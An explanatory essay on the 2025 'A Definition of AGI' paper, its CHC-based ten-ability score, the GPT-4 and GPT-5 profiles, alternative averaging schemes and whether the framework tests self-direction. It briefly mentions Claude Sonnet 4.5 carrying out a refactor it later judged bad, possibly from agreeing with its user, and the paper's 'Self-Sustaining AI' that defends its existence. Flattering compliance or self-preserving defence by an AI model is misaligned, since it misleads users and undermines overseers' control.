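# Defining AGI as the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and what the definition leaves out

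## The definition and the objection to it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a hypothetical AI system with the broad mental competence of a human being, rather than one that does a single kind of task well. The term goes back at least to 1997, when Mark Gubrud offered an early definition in a paper on nanotechnology and international security. Several companies now say AGI is their goal, but people still disagree about what would count as reaching it. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* describes people judging by benchmark results, a system's inner workings, its economic impact, or "vibes".

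*A Definition of AGI*, published in October 2025 by Hendrycks, Song and 31 colleagues, defines AGI as an AI system that "can match or exceed" a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". The paper turns this definition into something anyone can check, an AGI Score from 0% to 100% based on ten abilities that psychologists test in people. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

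The lead author, Dan Hendrycks, works at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation. His co-authors include the machine-learning researchers Yoshua Bengio and Dawn Song, the physicist Max Tegmark, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of large claims for language models. Another co-author, the psychologist Kevin McGrew, helped shape the theory of intelligence behind the ten abilities. People with such different expectations of AI can agree on one definition because it doesn't predict when AGI will arrive.

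They said they proposed the definition because the meaning of AGI kept shifting. Each time an AI system mastered something that had seemed to need a human mind, people changed the criteria, and debates about when AGI would arrive were unproductive. Adam Khoja, one of the 33, and Hiscott give an example in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025). Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, had just put AGI about a decade away, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic had written that "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026. Nobody can say how far the two men disagree without knowing whether they mean the same thing. Khoja and Hiscott claim only that the new definition gives debate a starting point, not that it captures what either man had in mind.

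### What the wording asks for

Hendrycks and colleagues require both versatility, which means breadth, and proficiency, which means depth. A system that wins medals in mathematics but cannot remember yesterday's conversation is not versatile, and one that knows a little about everything but has mastered nothing is not proficient. In their view, the AI systems of 2025 were narrower than educated people overall but far better at some particular tasks.

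Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a score of 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered every dimension in the tests. This standard is higher than the ordinary college graduate that the phrase "well-educated adult" may bring to mind. The dimensions include calculus, the mental rotation of shapes and keeping a musical beat, and many graduates would presumably lose points on at least one of them. The standard is still well below the pooled knowledge of all educated people, which Hendrycks and colleagues expressly reject as a superhuman standard.

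The word "can" also limits the definition to what a system is able to do when someone tests it. The definition doesn't cover how the system behaves when nobody is asking it anything, and the objection at the end of this section starts there.

### The theory of intelligence behind it

To make "cognitive versatility" measurable, "A Definition of AGI" divides human cognition into a list of abilities taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory. CHC theory is a classification of human mental abilities named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll.

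The map comes out of factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few hidden variables behind many test scores. Suppose a psychologist gives a thousand people four tests: vocabulary, history, number series and pattern puzzles. People who do well on one test tend to do well on the others, a regularity that psychologists call the positive manifold. But vocabulary and history will probably go together more closely with each other than either does with the puzzles, which suggests that they draw on something in common. In the simplest version of the method, each person's score on test *i* has two parts:

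score on test *i* = *λᵢ* × *F* + *eᵢ*

Here *F* is the person's standing on the hidden factor, *λᵢ* (the loading) is how strongly the test depends on that factor, and *eᵢ* combines what is specific to the test with measurement error. If all the variables are standardized, the predicted correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. If the loadings are 0.8 for vocabulary and 0.7 for history, the predicted correlation is 0.56. The analyst looks for the loadings that best reproduce all the observed correlations, and adds another factor when one is not enough.

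The factors usually correlate with each other too, so the analyst can run the procedure again on the factors. Repeating it produces a hierarchy. Narrow abilities, such as induction (working out a rule from examples), are at the bottom. Broad abilities are above them, such as fluid reasoning, the capacity to solve unfamiliar problems, which includes induction. Many researchers place a single general factor, *g*, at the top, which reflects the tendency of all the scores to rise and fall together.

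The number of abilities on the map depends on the version. *General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations for Mathematics* lists about eight broad abilities and more than 80 narrow ones; *The inter-association between face processing, intelligence, and autistic-like nonverbal communication* lists nine broad and over 100 narrow; *Cognitive–Mathematics Relations* lists 17 broad abilities. Researchers keep revising the map. For example, they used to treat learning new material and retrieving old material as one broad ability, but later split it in two. Hendrycks and colleagues follow the split, so memory storage and memory retrieval are separate items in their score.

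The three theorists never fully agreed. McGrew (2023), in *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, recounts how the test author Richard Woodcock brokered the joint name in 1999, largely for convenience, and compares the result to an arranged marriage. Horn thought *g* was a statistical abstraction with no counterpart in the brain. Carroll suspected that it had a biological basis but conceded it might be a "mathematical artifact". McGrew would now prefer to speak of CHC theories in the plural. This disagreement has limited consequences for the definition of AGI, because the ten abilities come from the middle level of the hierarchy, where the Cattell–Horn and Carroll models are largely similar.

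A deeper criticism is that the evidence for these theories is circular. Test designers based the Woodcock-Johnson batteries, a well-known family of intelligence tests, on the theories, and researchers then used data from the same batteries to confirm the theories. McGrew accepts that this criticism had some merit in the early years but considers it moot today. He cites an analysis of six test batteries, with more than 3,900 people, that supported the CHC classification of 65 of 66 tests. He worked on the Woodcock-Johnson revisions, so he has a stake in the matter, but evidence from several batteries does answer much of the criticism.

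Hendrycks and colleagues call CHC the most empirically validated model of human intelligence. They also had practical reasons for choosing it. Humans are the only existing example of general intelligence, and most major individual intelligence tests already follow the CHC design, so many existing tasks try to isolate one ability at a time. Testing abilities separately is especially useful with AI systems, which can often complete a broad task by using a strength to compensate for a weakness. For example, a model that can hold a very long text in its working memory can seem to remember a project when someone has pasted the project's whole history back in.

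However, an ability's absence from the list of ten is weak evidence that general intelligence can do without it. Factor analysis relies on differences between people's scores on the tests that researchers chose to give. If nearly every adult can do something, scores on it barely vary and no factor emerges, however vital the ability is. A familiar mental function may also lack its own entry because it is classed under other abilities. According to *How do we measure attention?*, a factor-analytic study of neuropsychological tests, CHC has no broad ability for attention, which falls under reasoning, working memory and speed instead. Other researchers have proposed treating executive function, the mental control that plans, starts, switches and inhibits actions, the same way.

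### The ten abilities

Each ability carries 10% of the AGI Score. The examples below paraphrase tasks that Hendrycks and colleagues use as illustrations.

| Ability | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete |
| Reading and writing | Everything from recognising letters to composing clear prose | Find the warranty period in a long document |
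| Mathematical ability | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | Work out how many pens someone has after several purchases |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems that habit and stored knowledge cannot solve | Fit three cities into a 14-day trip with few direct flights |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in active attention | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list |
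| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information from one session to later ones | Summarise the ending of a draft from the day before |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Reaching stored knowledge quickly, without inventing any | Notice that Napoleon never campaigned in South Africa |
| Visual processing | Perceiving, reasoning about and producing images and video | Pick out the same shape after a rotation |
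| Auditory processing | Speech, voice, rhythm and musical judgment | Decide whether two made-up words rhyme |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks fast | Copy as much of a passage as possible in a minute |

Eight of the ten match the usual CHC broad abilities almost one for one. The other two, reading and writing, and mathematics, are closer to what schools teach, though fuller versions of CHC also include them. Hendrycks and colleagues also adapted the contents to machines. CHC researchers mainly test retrieval for fluency, meaning how quickly ideas and words come to mind, but the paper adds precision because language models often state falsehoods with confidence.

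Hendrycks and colleagues spread social skill over several of the ten abilities instead of listing it separately. For instance, they count theory of mind (working out what another person knows or believes) as on-the-spot reasoning, and reading the emotion in a face as visual processing. On the paper's website, they group the abilities under four headings: acquired knowledge, perception, central executive and output. Despite the label "central executive", planning is the closest the list comes to testing whether a system can manage its own affairs. Planning is a narrow ability within on-the-spot reasoning, and someone else supplies the goal in its sample task, the 14-day trip.

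### What the authors chose not to measure

The paper defines human-level AI, not what it calls economy-level AI. A high score does not directly predict automation, and a product can earn billions without being generally intelligent; the paper's example is the iPhone. The paper therefore distinguishes its definition from the standard that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly used, an AI capable of generating $100 billion in profit.

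The definition also covers only mental abilities. It excludes motor skill and touch on the grounds that they depend on the quality of a machine's actuators and sensors. A system with no body could in principle score 100%, but it would have to see and hear, since two of the ten abilities are perceptual.

The framework is a collection of task descriptions rather than a fixed dataset. Hendrycks and colleagues describe what a system should be able to do, such as telling whether the events in a short video are physically possible. Sometimes they also name an existing dataset, and they usually treat success on it as necessary but not sufficient. Evaluators can therefore use the best tests available and reword questions to catch a system that has trained on the published ones. But two careful graders may give the same system different totals. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and leave readers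 to decide whether a grader's judgment is reasonable. They also acknowledge that their examples are in English and reflect particular cultures.

The paper also separates AGI from several other kinds of AI that might arrive before or after it. "Replacement AI" does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, including physical work. "Self-Sustaining AI" can operate on its own indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence. So the paper does consider machines that run without human help, but under a different name from AGI.

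### The objection

A reader commenting on issue 139 of Zvi Mowshowitz's AI newsletter, from October 2025, called the wording of the definition "pretty good" but wanted self-direction added to the chart of abilities. The commenter argued that an AI falls too far below human functioning if it stays passive until someone prompts it or cannot keep itself in continuous operation, and that working memory and long-term memory storage cover only part of the shortfall. The commenter had in mind trials such as the AI Village, where AI agents work on open-ended goals, and Anthropic's experiment in which its model Claude ran a vending stand. The comment is a few sentences long and offers no data, so it should be judged on its reasoning.

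The remark runs together three traits that can come apart.

Self-direction is choosing, starting and stopping one's own actions without being told to each time. A person shows it by noticing that the kitchen is dirty, deciding to clean it and stopping when it is clean enough. A chatbot that writes an excellent cleaning plan on request is following an instruction, so the plan is not evidence of self-direction.

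Persistence is holding to a goal over long periods, through interruptions and setbacks. It does not require self-direction, since someone else may set the goal. A contractor who spends a year on a client's building, despite bad weather and late deliveries, is persistent in pursuing the client's goal. A person can also be self-directed without being persistent, such as someone who regularly starts projects of their own but drops them within days.

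A system operates autonomously if it runs continuously without a person to restart, correct or supply it. This does not require much intelligence. A weather station with a solar panel may run for years untouched, though it makes no choices and does not pursue a goal through difficulties. Conversely, a hospital patient who depends on nurses and machines to stay alive may still direct a company from bed.

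Of the three traits, autonomous operation comes closest to what Hendrycks and colleagues call Self-Sustaining AI, though a Self-Sustaining AI must also acquire resources and defend itself. Neither self-direction nor persistence is listed separately among the ten abilities. A system could have either trait and still need an engineer to restart it every morning, so showing that a system has one of the three is little evidence that it has the other two.

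## Adding up and reading the scores

The AGI Score is the sum of the scores for ten abilities, each worth up to 10 points, so a system can lack one ability entirely and still score 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a system with this total but a zero for long-term memory storage would have a form of "amnesia" that severely limits what it can do. They provide the total for convenience but warn that it could mislead, and they recommend reporting the cognitive profile, which shows the ten scores separately.

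The table gives their profiles of GPT-4 and GPT-5, with each score as a percentage of the full marks for that ability.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80 | 90 |
| Reading and writing | 60 | 100 |
| Mathematical ability | 40 | 100 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 70 |
| Working memory | 20 | 40 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 40 | 40 |
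| Visual processing | 0 | 40 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 60 |
| Speed | 30 | 30 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5's 57% combines uneven scores, so it doesn't mean that GPT-5 is slightly more than halfway to human competence in everything. A system that scored 57% on every ability would get the same total, but it would remember some of yesterday's conversation and get many sums wrong, whereas GPT-5 remembered none of it and got most sums right.

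Some gaps are also hidden in the profile, because each ability score is a sum of parts with unequal weights. In auditory processing, speech recognition accounts for 4 of the 10 points and rhythm for 1. GPT-5 earned its 60% by transcribing speech and having a fairly natural voice. It scored zero on rhythm, musical judgment and telling speech sounds apart. Planning and moving a mouse pointer quickly each account for 1 of the 100 total points.

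### When a strength covers for a missing ability

Hendrycks and colleagues call it a "capability contortion" when a system uses a strength to make up for a serious weakness. Their main example is the use of a long context window (the text a model can take into account at once) in place of long-term memory. This is slow and expensive, and they argue that it fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

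The other example is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up documents and adds them to the model's prompt. This reduces false statements, which makes the model's own recall look more reliable than it is. It can also hide the fact that the model has no memory that grows with its experience.

When a model remembers a client's preferences, an evaluator needs to know where the system kept them before giving it credit for memory storage. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, suggests removing any support the model relied on and testing again. He imagines a model that scores 70% on reasoning problems but only 30% on similar problems a day later in a new session, a drop that a single test would miss.

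Krakauer (2026) disagrees in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. He points out that people think with notebooks, libraries and calculators, and compares testing a model without its tools to testing a literate person who isn't allowed to write. This is a good argument for testing the whole system before deciding whether to use it, but it is weaker when applied to the AGI Score, which borrows its tasks from tests that people normally take without notes or a search engine. Hendrycks and colleagues don't object to added parts in principle, since they suggest that a real long-term memory might be a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights. An evaluator can report results with and without the supports.

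### Different weights

Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, but accept that other weights could be reasonable. Reynolds thinks equal weights are a mistake because some failures matter more than others. For example, a system that retains nothing can't build on its experience, while a slow system can still learn over time.

He proposes to set each ability's weight mainly by its *g*-loading, which is how strongly the ability correlates with the general factor in people. The remaining 10% to 40% of each weight comes from a judgment about which abilities the others depend on. In his example, reasoning gets 14%, knowledge and mathematics 13% each, and speed 6%. With these weights, GPT-5's total rises to about 64% and GPT-4's to about 30%.

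Reynolds's example gives memory storage a weight of only 7%, so the imaginary system with nine perfect abilities and no storage would score 93% instead of 90%. This is odd for a proposal that starts from the importance of memory. Reynolds calls the weights illustrative and would revise them after experiments on AI systems. But a *g*-loading, like any result of factor analysis, can be modest even for an essential ability.

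However the abilities are weighted in a sum, a zero on one of them lowers the total by at most that ability's weight. Anyone who thinks a system without memory is nowhere near AGI therefore has to either give memory a very large weight or combine the scores some other way than by adding them.

### Averages that penalise gaps

Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, distinguishes a system's average-case performance from its worst-case performance, which is its result on whatever it does worst. The AGI Score is an average, but Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest components, and that analogy fits a worst-case score better.

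Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a family of averages that covers both. If *s₁* to *s₁₀* are the scores on the ten abilities, the generalized mean is:

AGIₚ = ((*s₁ᵖ* + *s₂ᵖ* + … + *s₁₀ᵖ*) / 10)^(1/*p*)

The exponent *p* controls how much a strength can make up for a weakness. At *p* = 1 the formula is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores pull the result down more. At *p* = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, and at *p* = −1 it is the harmonic mean. As *p* falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest of the ten scores.

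The calculation of GPT-5's result at *p* = 0.5 starts with the square roots of its ten scores, written as fractions. The roots include 1 for mathematics, about 0.84 for reasoning, and 0 for memory storage. They average about 0.70, and squaring this gives 0.49, or 49%.

Fourati doesn't want the result to depend on a single exponent, so he averages AGIₚ over every *p* from −1 to 1 by dividing the area under its curve by the width of the range. The next table applies each method to the published profiles and to the imaginary system without memory storage, leaving zero scores unchanged.

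| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Nine perfect abilities, no storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (*p* = 1) | 27% | 57% | 90% |
| Reynolds's example weights | 30% | 64% | 93% |
| *p* = 0.5 | 15% | 49% | 81% |
| Geometric mean (*p* = 0) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Area under the curve | 7% | 22% | 36% |

When *p* is 0 or less, a single score of zero makes the result zero. Half the range therefore adds nothing to the area, and a system with one true zero cannot score above about 36%.

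Fourati's published figures differ slightly. He starts from a GPT-5 total of 58% and reports an area of 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4. He also replaces every zero with a floor of 10⁻⁶ to keep the score at *p* = 0 from falling to zero, which gives GPT-5 16%. That result depends on the choice of floor. With the published profile, a floor of one hundredth of full marks would give about 39%, and a floor of one trillionth would give about 4%.

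The same sensitivity affects real scores. Raising GPT-5's memory storage score from 0% to 1% would lift its geometric mean from 0% to 39%, but its ordinary average by only a tenth of a point. Fourati simulates a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% on storage and is otherwise unchanged. Its ordinary average would be only 3 points higher than GPT-5's, but its geometric mean would be about 54%. The strict averages therefore depend most on scores near zero, where a grader has the least evidence.

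Fourati supports his measure by comparing its scores with results on other tests. Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, which is closer to the 24% his measure gives the model than to its ordinary average of 58%. GPT-4 scored about 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, which is close to the 7% it gets on his measure. This is weak evidence, because a model's percentage on a puzzle set depends on how hard the designers made the puzzles. An easier set would have favoured the ordinary average.

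Fourati's second test used 17 published benchmarks and four newer models. Gemini 3 Pro had the largest area, at 67%, not far below its ordinary average of 72%. However, a model could do well without retaining anything from one session to the next, because none of the benchmarks measures that ability. Fourati acknowledges that a total reflects only what its tests cover. A low score on a very hard test also lowers the strict averages as if the model lacked an essential ability. GPT-5.1 has an ordinary average of 58% on the same benchmarks, but its harmonic mean is about 11%, mostly because it scored 1% on a set of very difficult contest problems.

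Strict averages can also misjudge people. A profoundly deaf adult could score zero on auditory processing, which would make their general intelligence zero under the geometric mean. Fourati's principle that a very low score in any essential ability rules out generality may be right for memory storage, but it is wrong for hearing. People have to decide which abilities are essential, because the formula doesn't specify them.

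The choice of average affects claims about how far away AGI is and how fast systems are approaching it. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, for example, the total roughly doubled on the ordinary average and tripled on the area. The choice doesn't affect whether a system counts as AGI, because each of these averages gives 100% only when every ability is at 100%.

### Do human abilities carry over to machines?

Psychologists call a test reliable if it gives consistent results, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) explains that they check both on a sample of people who represent those who will take the test. The evidence for CHC theory also comes from samples of people. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) separates the theory's independent origin from later decisions about how to adapt the tests to AI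 and weight the results. Evidence for the theory in people does little to show whether those decisions were right.

*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) objects to using human tests on AI because researchers have calibrated them on human populations. Comparing two groups with a test requires measurement invariance, which means that the test measures the same thing in the same way in both. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) adds that a model's training data contain many similar tests, so memorising them could be enough for a high score. Rewording the questions helps against memorised answers but doesn't establish invariance.

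In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave text versions of 13 psychological tasks to 54 openly available language models and compared the results with published human data. The models repeated nine digits in order 75% of the time, compared with 33% for people, but repeated three digits backwards only 61% of the time, compared with 96% for people. A psychologist could safely assume that a person who can repeat nine digits can also reverse three, but that assumption fails for these models. The digits also remained available to the models throughout, so the task did not test how much they could hold in memory. The largest model had 141 billion parameters, and the leading commercial models may do better. Still, the finding is a reason to test each part of an ability rather than infer one part from another.

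Krakauer investigated whether AI abilities fall into the same groups as human ones by treating models as if they were people taking a set of tests. He collected published scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released from 2019 to 2025. More than half of the possible scores were missing, but 19 models had results on all of five benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school and competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. He used principal component analysis, a relative of factor analysis, to find the combination of scores that accounts for the most variation. This first component accounted for 90% of the variation among the 19 models, compared with a typical 40% to 60% among people.

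Part of this is because later models beat earlier ones at almost everything. When Krakauer removed this trend over time, the figure fell to 77%. He also compared models released close together, and found that the first component accounted for 92% of the variation among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 77% among seven from April to September 2024. He attributes that fall to specialisation, as companies began to build models for code or for long chains of reasoning. After September 2024, a second component seemed to emerge, but he had only four models from that period, and no second component passed his statistical test in any analysis.

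Krakauer also argues that the models trade some skills off against others, because most of the correlations turn negative once he removes the first component. This doesn't follow, since the five benchmarks contribute almost equally to that component. Removing it leaves each model with five remainders that add up to roughly zero, so if one is high, others have to be low. This arithmetic alone would produce an average correlation of about −0.25, close to the −0.24 that Krakauer reports.

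The dominant first component is better supported, because it also appears in larger samples. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor explains 75% of the variation among 156 models on 10 benchmarks. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac studied 591 models and expected to find separate CHC factors, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), they instead found one general factor, which explained about 66% of the variation, and a second that combined reading and writing with specialist knowledge.

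Hou and colleagues sorted their 13 tasks into five groups that psychologists would recognise, such as working memory and cognitive control. They then tested whether a model's results on one task helped predict its results on others in the same group, after accounting for its general level. Tasks in these groups predicted each other no more reliably than tasks in random groups of the same size. But the groups are not the CHC abilities, and each has only two or three tasks, so the test could have missed real groupings. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) derives its categories from the models' results and splits broad ones such as reasoning into several narrower skills. The number of abilities that researchers find in AI evidently depends on the tests and method they use, as it does with people.

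The ten abilities are still useful as a checklist. A strong general factor means that models which are better at one thing tend to be better at others, but any one model can still be better at some things than others. If every model scored zero on memory storage, factor analysis would miss the gap, just as it misses abilities that nearly every adult has. A list taken from human psychology can reveal that gap because it was drawn up without looking at what models do well.

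The main criticisms of CHC theory affect what a score on the checklist means. Many concern the general factor *g*, and Krakauer summarises them. Louis Thurstone and Howard Gardner objected that *g* hides distinct abilities, and Robert Sternberg objected that it favours analytical thinking over creative and practical thinking. Others accept that people's test scores correlate but deny that one underlying capacity is the reason. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that each test draws on many small elements of the mind, and that scores correlate because tests share some of these elements. Process overlap theory also attributes the correlations to shared mental processes, while mutualism attributes them to abilities helping each other grow during development. Hendrycks and colleagues don't discuss these objections in detail, but they refer readers to critical papers by John Wasserman and by Gary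 Canivez and Eric Youngstrom.

If any of these explanations is right, the pattern in human scores reflects how human minds work and develop, and a machine needn't share it. The simplest reading of the AGI Score, that the system could do these tasks when tested, would still hold. But we would have less reason to accept the stronger reading, that a system scoring 70% on reasoning has 70% of a human capacity called fluid reasoning.

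### Who would score 100%?

Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) point out in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* that the scale is criterion-referenced, meaning that it measures performance against a fixed standard. An AGI Score of 100% requires mastery of every tested dimension. It is not equivalent to an IQ of 100, which is the average of a population because IQ scores are norm-referenced.

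It is hard to say how many adults would score 100%. In the main text of their paper, Hendrycks and colleagues report scores for two AI models and none for people. But the share of adults who would score 100% can't be larger than the share who would pass the hardest part. One sample calculus task is to find the *k* for which the integral of *kxe*^(−2*x*) from zero to infinity equals 1. Many people with a degree in history or law would presumably fail it.

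Hendrycks and colleagues divide the ten abilities into 47 separately scored parts, so small chances of failure also add up. If an adult had a 99% chance of full marks on each part, independently of the others, the chance of full marks on all of them would be about 62%. At 95% per part, it would be about 9%. Human abilities are correlated, so failures would cluster in the same people, and the real share of graduates with full marks would be higher than this calculation suggests, though probably still a minority.

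To measure the share, researchers would have to give every test to the same people. Separate baselines for each test don't show who passes all of them. Hou and colleagues had only 13 tasks and found human data for each one, but no group of people had taken them all.

Without such a baseline, 57% is only a share of a checklist. Jolakoski and colleagues do calculate a ratio to a human reference, and put GPT-5's profile at about 54% of it. They leave out vision and hearing, combine the other eight abilities into two groups, and compare the result with reference values for humans that they chose for their model. They say this is not a validated comparison of human and machine intelligence. Their formula would give a system with no abilities a score of about −10, so its results can't literally be fractions of human intelligence.

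GPT-5 is thus 43 points short of complete mastery, but presumably closer to an ordinary graduate's score. Comparing one ability at a time avoids some of this uncertainty. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* reads the definition as requiring parity with a well-educated adult across the whole profile. By that standard GPT-5 failed, regardless of the average graduate's total score, because unlike almost any healthy adult, it could not remember anything from the day before.

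## Checking the tests for self-direction, persistence and autonomous operation

The newsletter reader's objection can be written as four premises and a conclusion:

1. To match a well-educated adult's cognitive proficiency, a system needs every mental capacity that such an adult relies on to function.
2. Adults start and stop actions without outside input, and they keep functioning from one day to the next.
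3. A system that stays passive until someone prompts it, or that cannot keep itself running, does not do this.
4. Better memory would close part of the gap but not all of it.
5. So a system could have all ten abilities and still fall below the human standard.

The conclusion also depends on the ten abilities not already covering these traits, which is a matter of checking the tests.

The first premise, which the reader never states, is the easiest to dispute because a capacity has to be mental to count. Hendrycks and colleagues left out motor skill for this reason. Deciding what to do next seems mental, but electricity, servers and someone to pay for them seem to belong with the body, so the argument is stronger for self-direction and persistence than for autonomous operation. The reader supports the second and third premises by saying we would regard an adult who couldn't start and stop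 actions unaided as disabled, but this analogy needs clinical evidence.

The fourth premise is plausible. A chatbot with a perfect memory could have a client's Friday deadline stored and still do nothing until a message arrived. But memory matters a good deal for persistence, since a system that loses its goal overnight can't continue pursuing it the next day. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #64* calls long-term memory storage the critical bottleneck, which may well be right for long projects.

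### Who else has raised it

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter, did not make this objection in his own remarks on the definition. In *AI #139* (2025) he wrote that he would not take the details too seriously, that he had many disagreements, some of them more than nitpicks, and that he might think of the proposal as another benchmark. The missing traits are a smaller problem for a benchmark than for a definition of AGI, because nobody expects one benchmark to cover everything that matters.

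*a bad definition of agi*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in October 2025, makes a related complaint. Its author asked the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to restructure some code. The model followed the instructions exactly and made the code more confusing. When the author then asked whether the change had been a good idea, the model said it had not. The essay compares this to a hairdresser who gives you exactly the cut you asked for and then tells you it looks awful. The model started the task without trouble but failed to stop or object when it apparently had grounds to. However, this is a single exchange, and the model may have just been agreeing with its user, since asking whether a change was a good idea hints that it wasn't.

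Many people have wanted autonomy in the definition of AGI for other reasons. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* describes the original idea as an autonomous computer that could do any human task, including making coffee. Most researchers narrowed the idea when robotics fell behind computing, but some still want AGI to include autonomy on tasks not specified in advance. OpenAI's charter uses the phrase "highly autonomous systems" (Scientific American, *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*). *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) proposes measuring autonomy separately from performance and generality.

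According to jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)*, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence in 2008 as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". This definition is closer to persistence than to self-direction, since an agent can achieve goals that someone else gave it. Legg and Hutter also thought that criteria based on human mental processes were too narrow, because machines might work differently. By their reasoning, self-direction belongs on the list only if it affects what the system achieves, not just because people have it.

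### The items that come closest

Nine items on the list, each worth 1 of the 100 points, come closest to requiring a system to act on its own.

| Item | What the tester provides | What the system has to contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | A goal and its constraints | The steps, in writing |
| Adaptation | Cards to sort, and a verdict on each attempt | The hidden rule, and a new one when it changes |
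| Personalization adherence | A preference, and later a task | Following the preference without a reminder |
| Procedural association | A procedure, and later an order to use it | The remembered steps |
| Natural conversation | Someone to talk to | Good timing |
| Simple reaction time | A signal to wait for | A fast response when it comes |
| Dual n-back | A stream of images and a stream of sounds | Spotting repeats as they occur |
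| Long video questions | A film, then questions about it | Following the film to the end |
| Pointer fluency | A small job on a screen | Doing it with the mouse |

Hendrycks and colleagues define planning as devising a sequence of actions. To earn the point, a system must score at least 90% on each of two existing datasets: Natural Plan, which includes trips like the 14-day one, and a set of block-stacking problems from PlanBench. Both require only a correct written plan. The system never has to book the flights or decide whether to rearrange or abandon the trip when the airline cancels one.

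GPT-5 earned the planning point, but it still made errors when acting as an agent. Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and many colleagues ran nine models as agents on nine benchmarks, one of which simulates customer service. In Kapoor's summary, which Mowshowitz quotes, agents booked flights from the wrong airport, refunded customers too much and charged the wrong credit card. Even GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, leading models at the time, made errors of this sort. The agents were assigned these tasks, so the errors are no evidence about self-direction, but they do show that a model's written plan is a poor guide to how well it will carry out the plan.

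The adaptation item uses the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which psychologists use to assess executive function. The cards differ in the colour, shape and number of their symbols. The test-taker sorts each card without being told which feature counts, and the tester says only "right" or "wrong". After a while the tester changes the rule without warning. A system earns the point if it makes fewer than 15 errors in total and hasn't memorised the test. GPT-5 did not earn it. The test makes a system stop doing something that used to work, which is part of what the objection requires, but the system stops because the tester has just told it that it was wrong. Someone who realises halfway through a project that it isn't worth finishing usually gets no such signal.

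Personalization adherence is the only item whose description calls for "unprompted" behaviour. In one example, a user tells the system always to use the Oxford comma, or to sign formal emails in a particular way. After a week's worth of other experiences, a tester asks for a piece of writing without repeating the preference and checks whether the system followed it. Only the use of the preference is unprompted, since the tester requests the writing. In another, the user reports a change in weight, and the tester later asks for a calculation that depends on it.

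The test for procedural association doesn't check whether a system acts unprompted, because the tester hands over the data and tells the system to clean it. The task's description suggests more, since the system learns a way of cleaning up data to apply whenever it sees a certain kind of dataset. If it did so each time such a dataset arrived, it would be acting on a standing instruction.

A strict grader could ask for more under personalization adherence. Applying a preference "unprompted over time" might include sending the user a summary every Friday, and a system that only answers messages would fail. Graders have some room to read the test this way because the published examples are not exhaustive. The system would lose only one point, but a system that scores 99% has not reached AGI by this definition. Even so, passing would show only that the system could follow a schedule the user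 had chosen.

The tests of timing rule out a narrower kind of passivity, because a system has to keep watching and act without a new message to pass them. For simple reaction time, a tester may talk for a while and ask the system to say "beep" at every letter Q, or play a video and ask for a response to each blue flash. A chatbot that reads its input only after the user presses "send" could not react to a flash halfway through the video. In the dual n-back test, the system follows images and sounds together and reports when either matches the one from two steps earlier. In natural conversation, it has to avoid both long delays and too many interruptions. The tester still decides what the system should watch for, and the whole exercise takes only minutes.

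The tests also give some credit for speaking up uninvited, the subject of the complaint about Claude Sonnet 4.5. Four points depend on avoiding false statements, and some of the sample questions contain false premises. For example, a tester asks about the context of Winston Churchill's inaugural address of 1961, and the system has to point out, unprompted, that the famous line wasn't Churchill's. However, a system could catch every factual error of this kind and still carry out every unwise request.

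Persistence gets very little testing. The longest single task is to follow a film of up to three hours. The tests of memory storage usually specify an interval of "48 hours' worth of experiences", which is an amount of material and doesn't require the system to work for two days. Testers must open a new session before they check whether the system still remembers a story or a phone number. They never check whether it is still pursuing a goal it had before the break, or whether it gives up on a long project when it meets obstacles.

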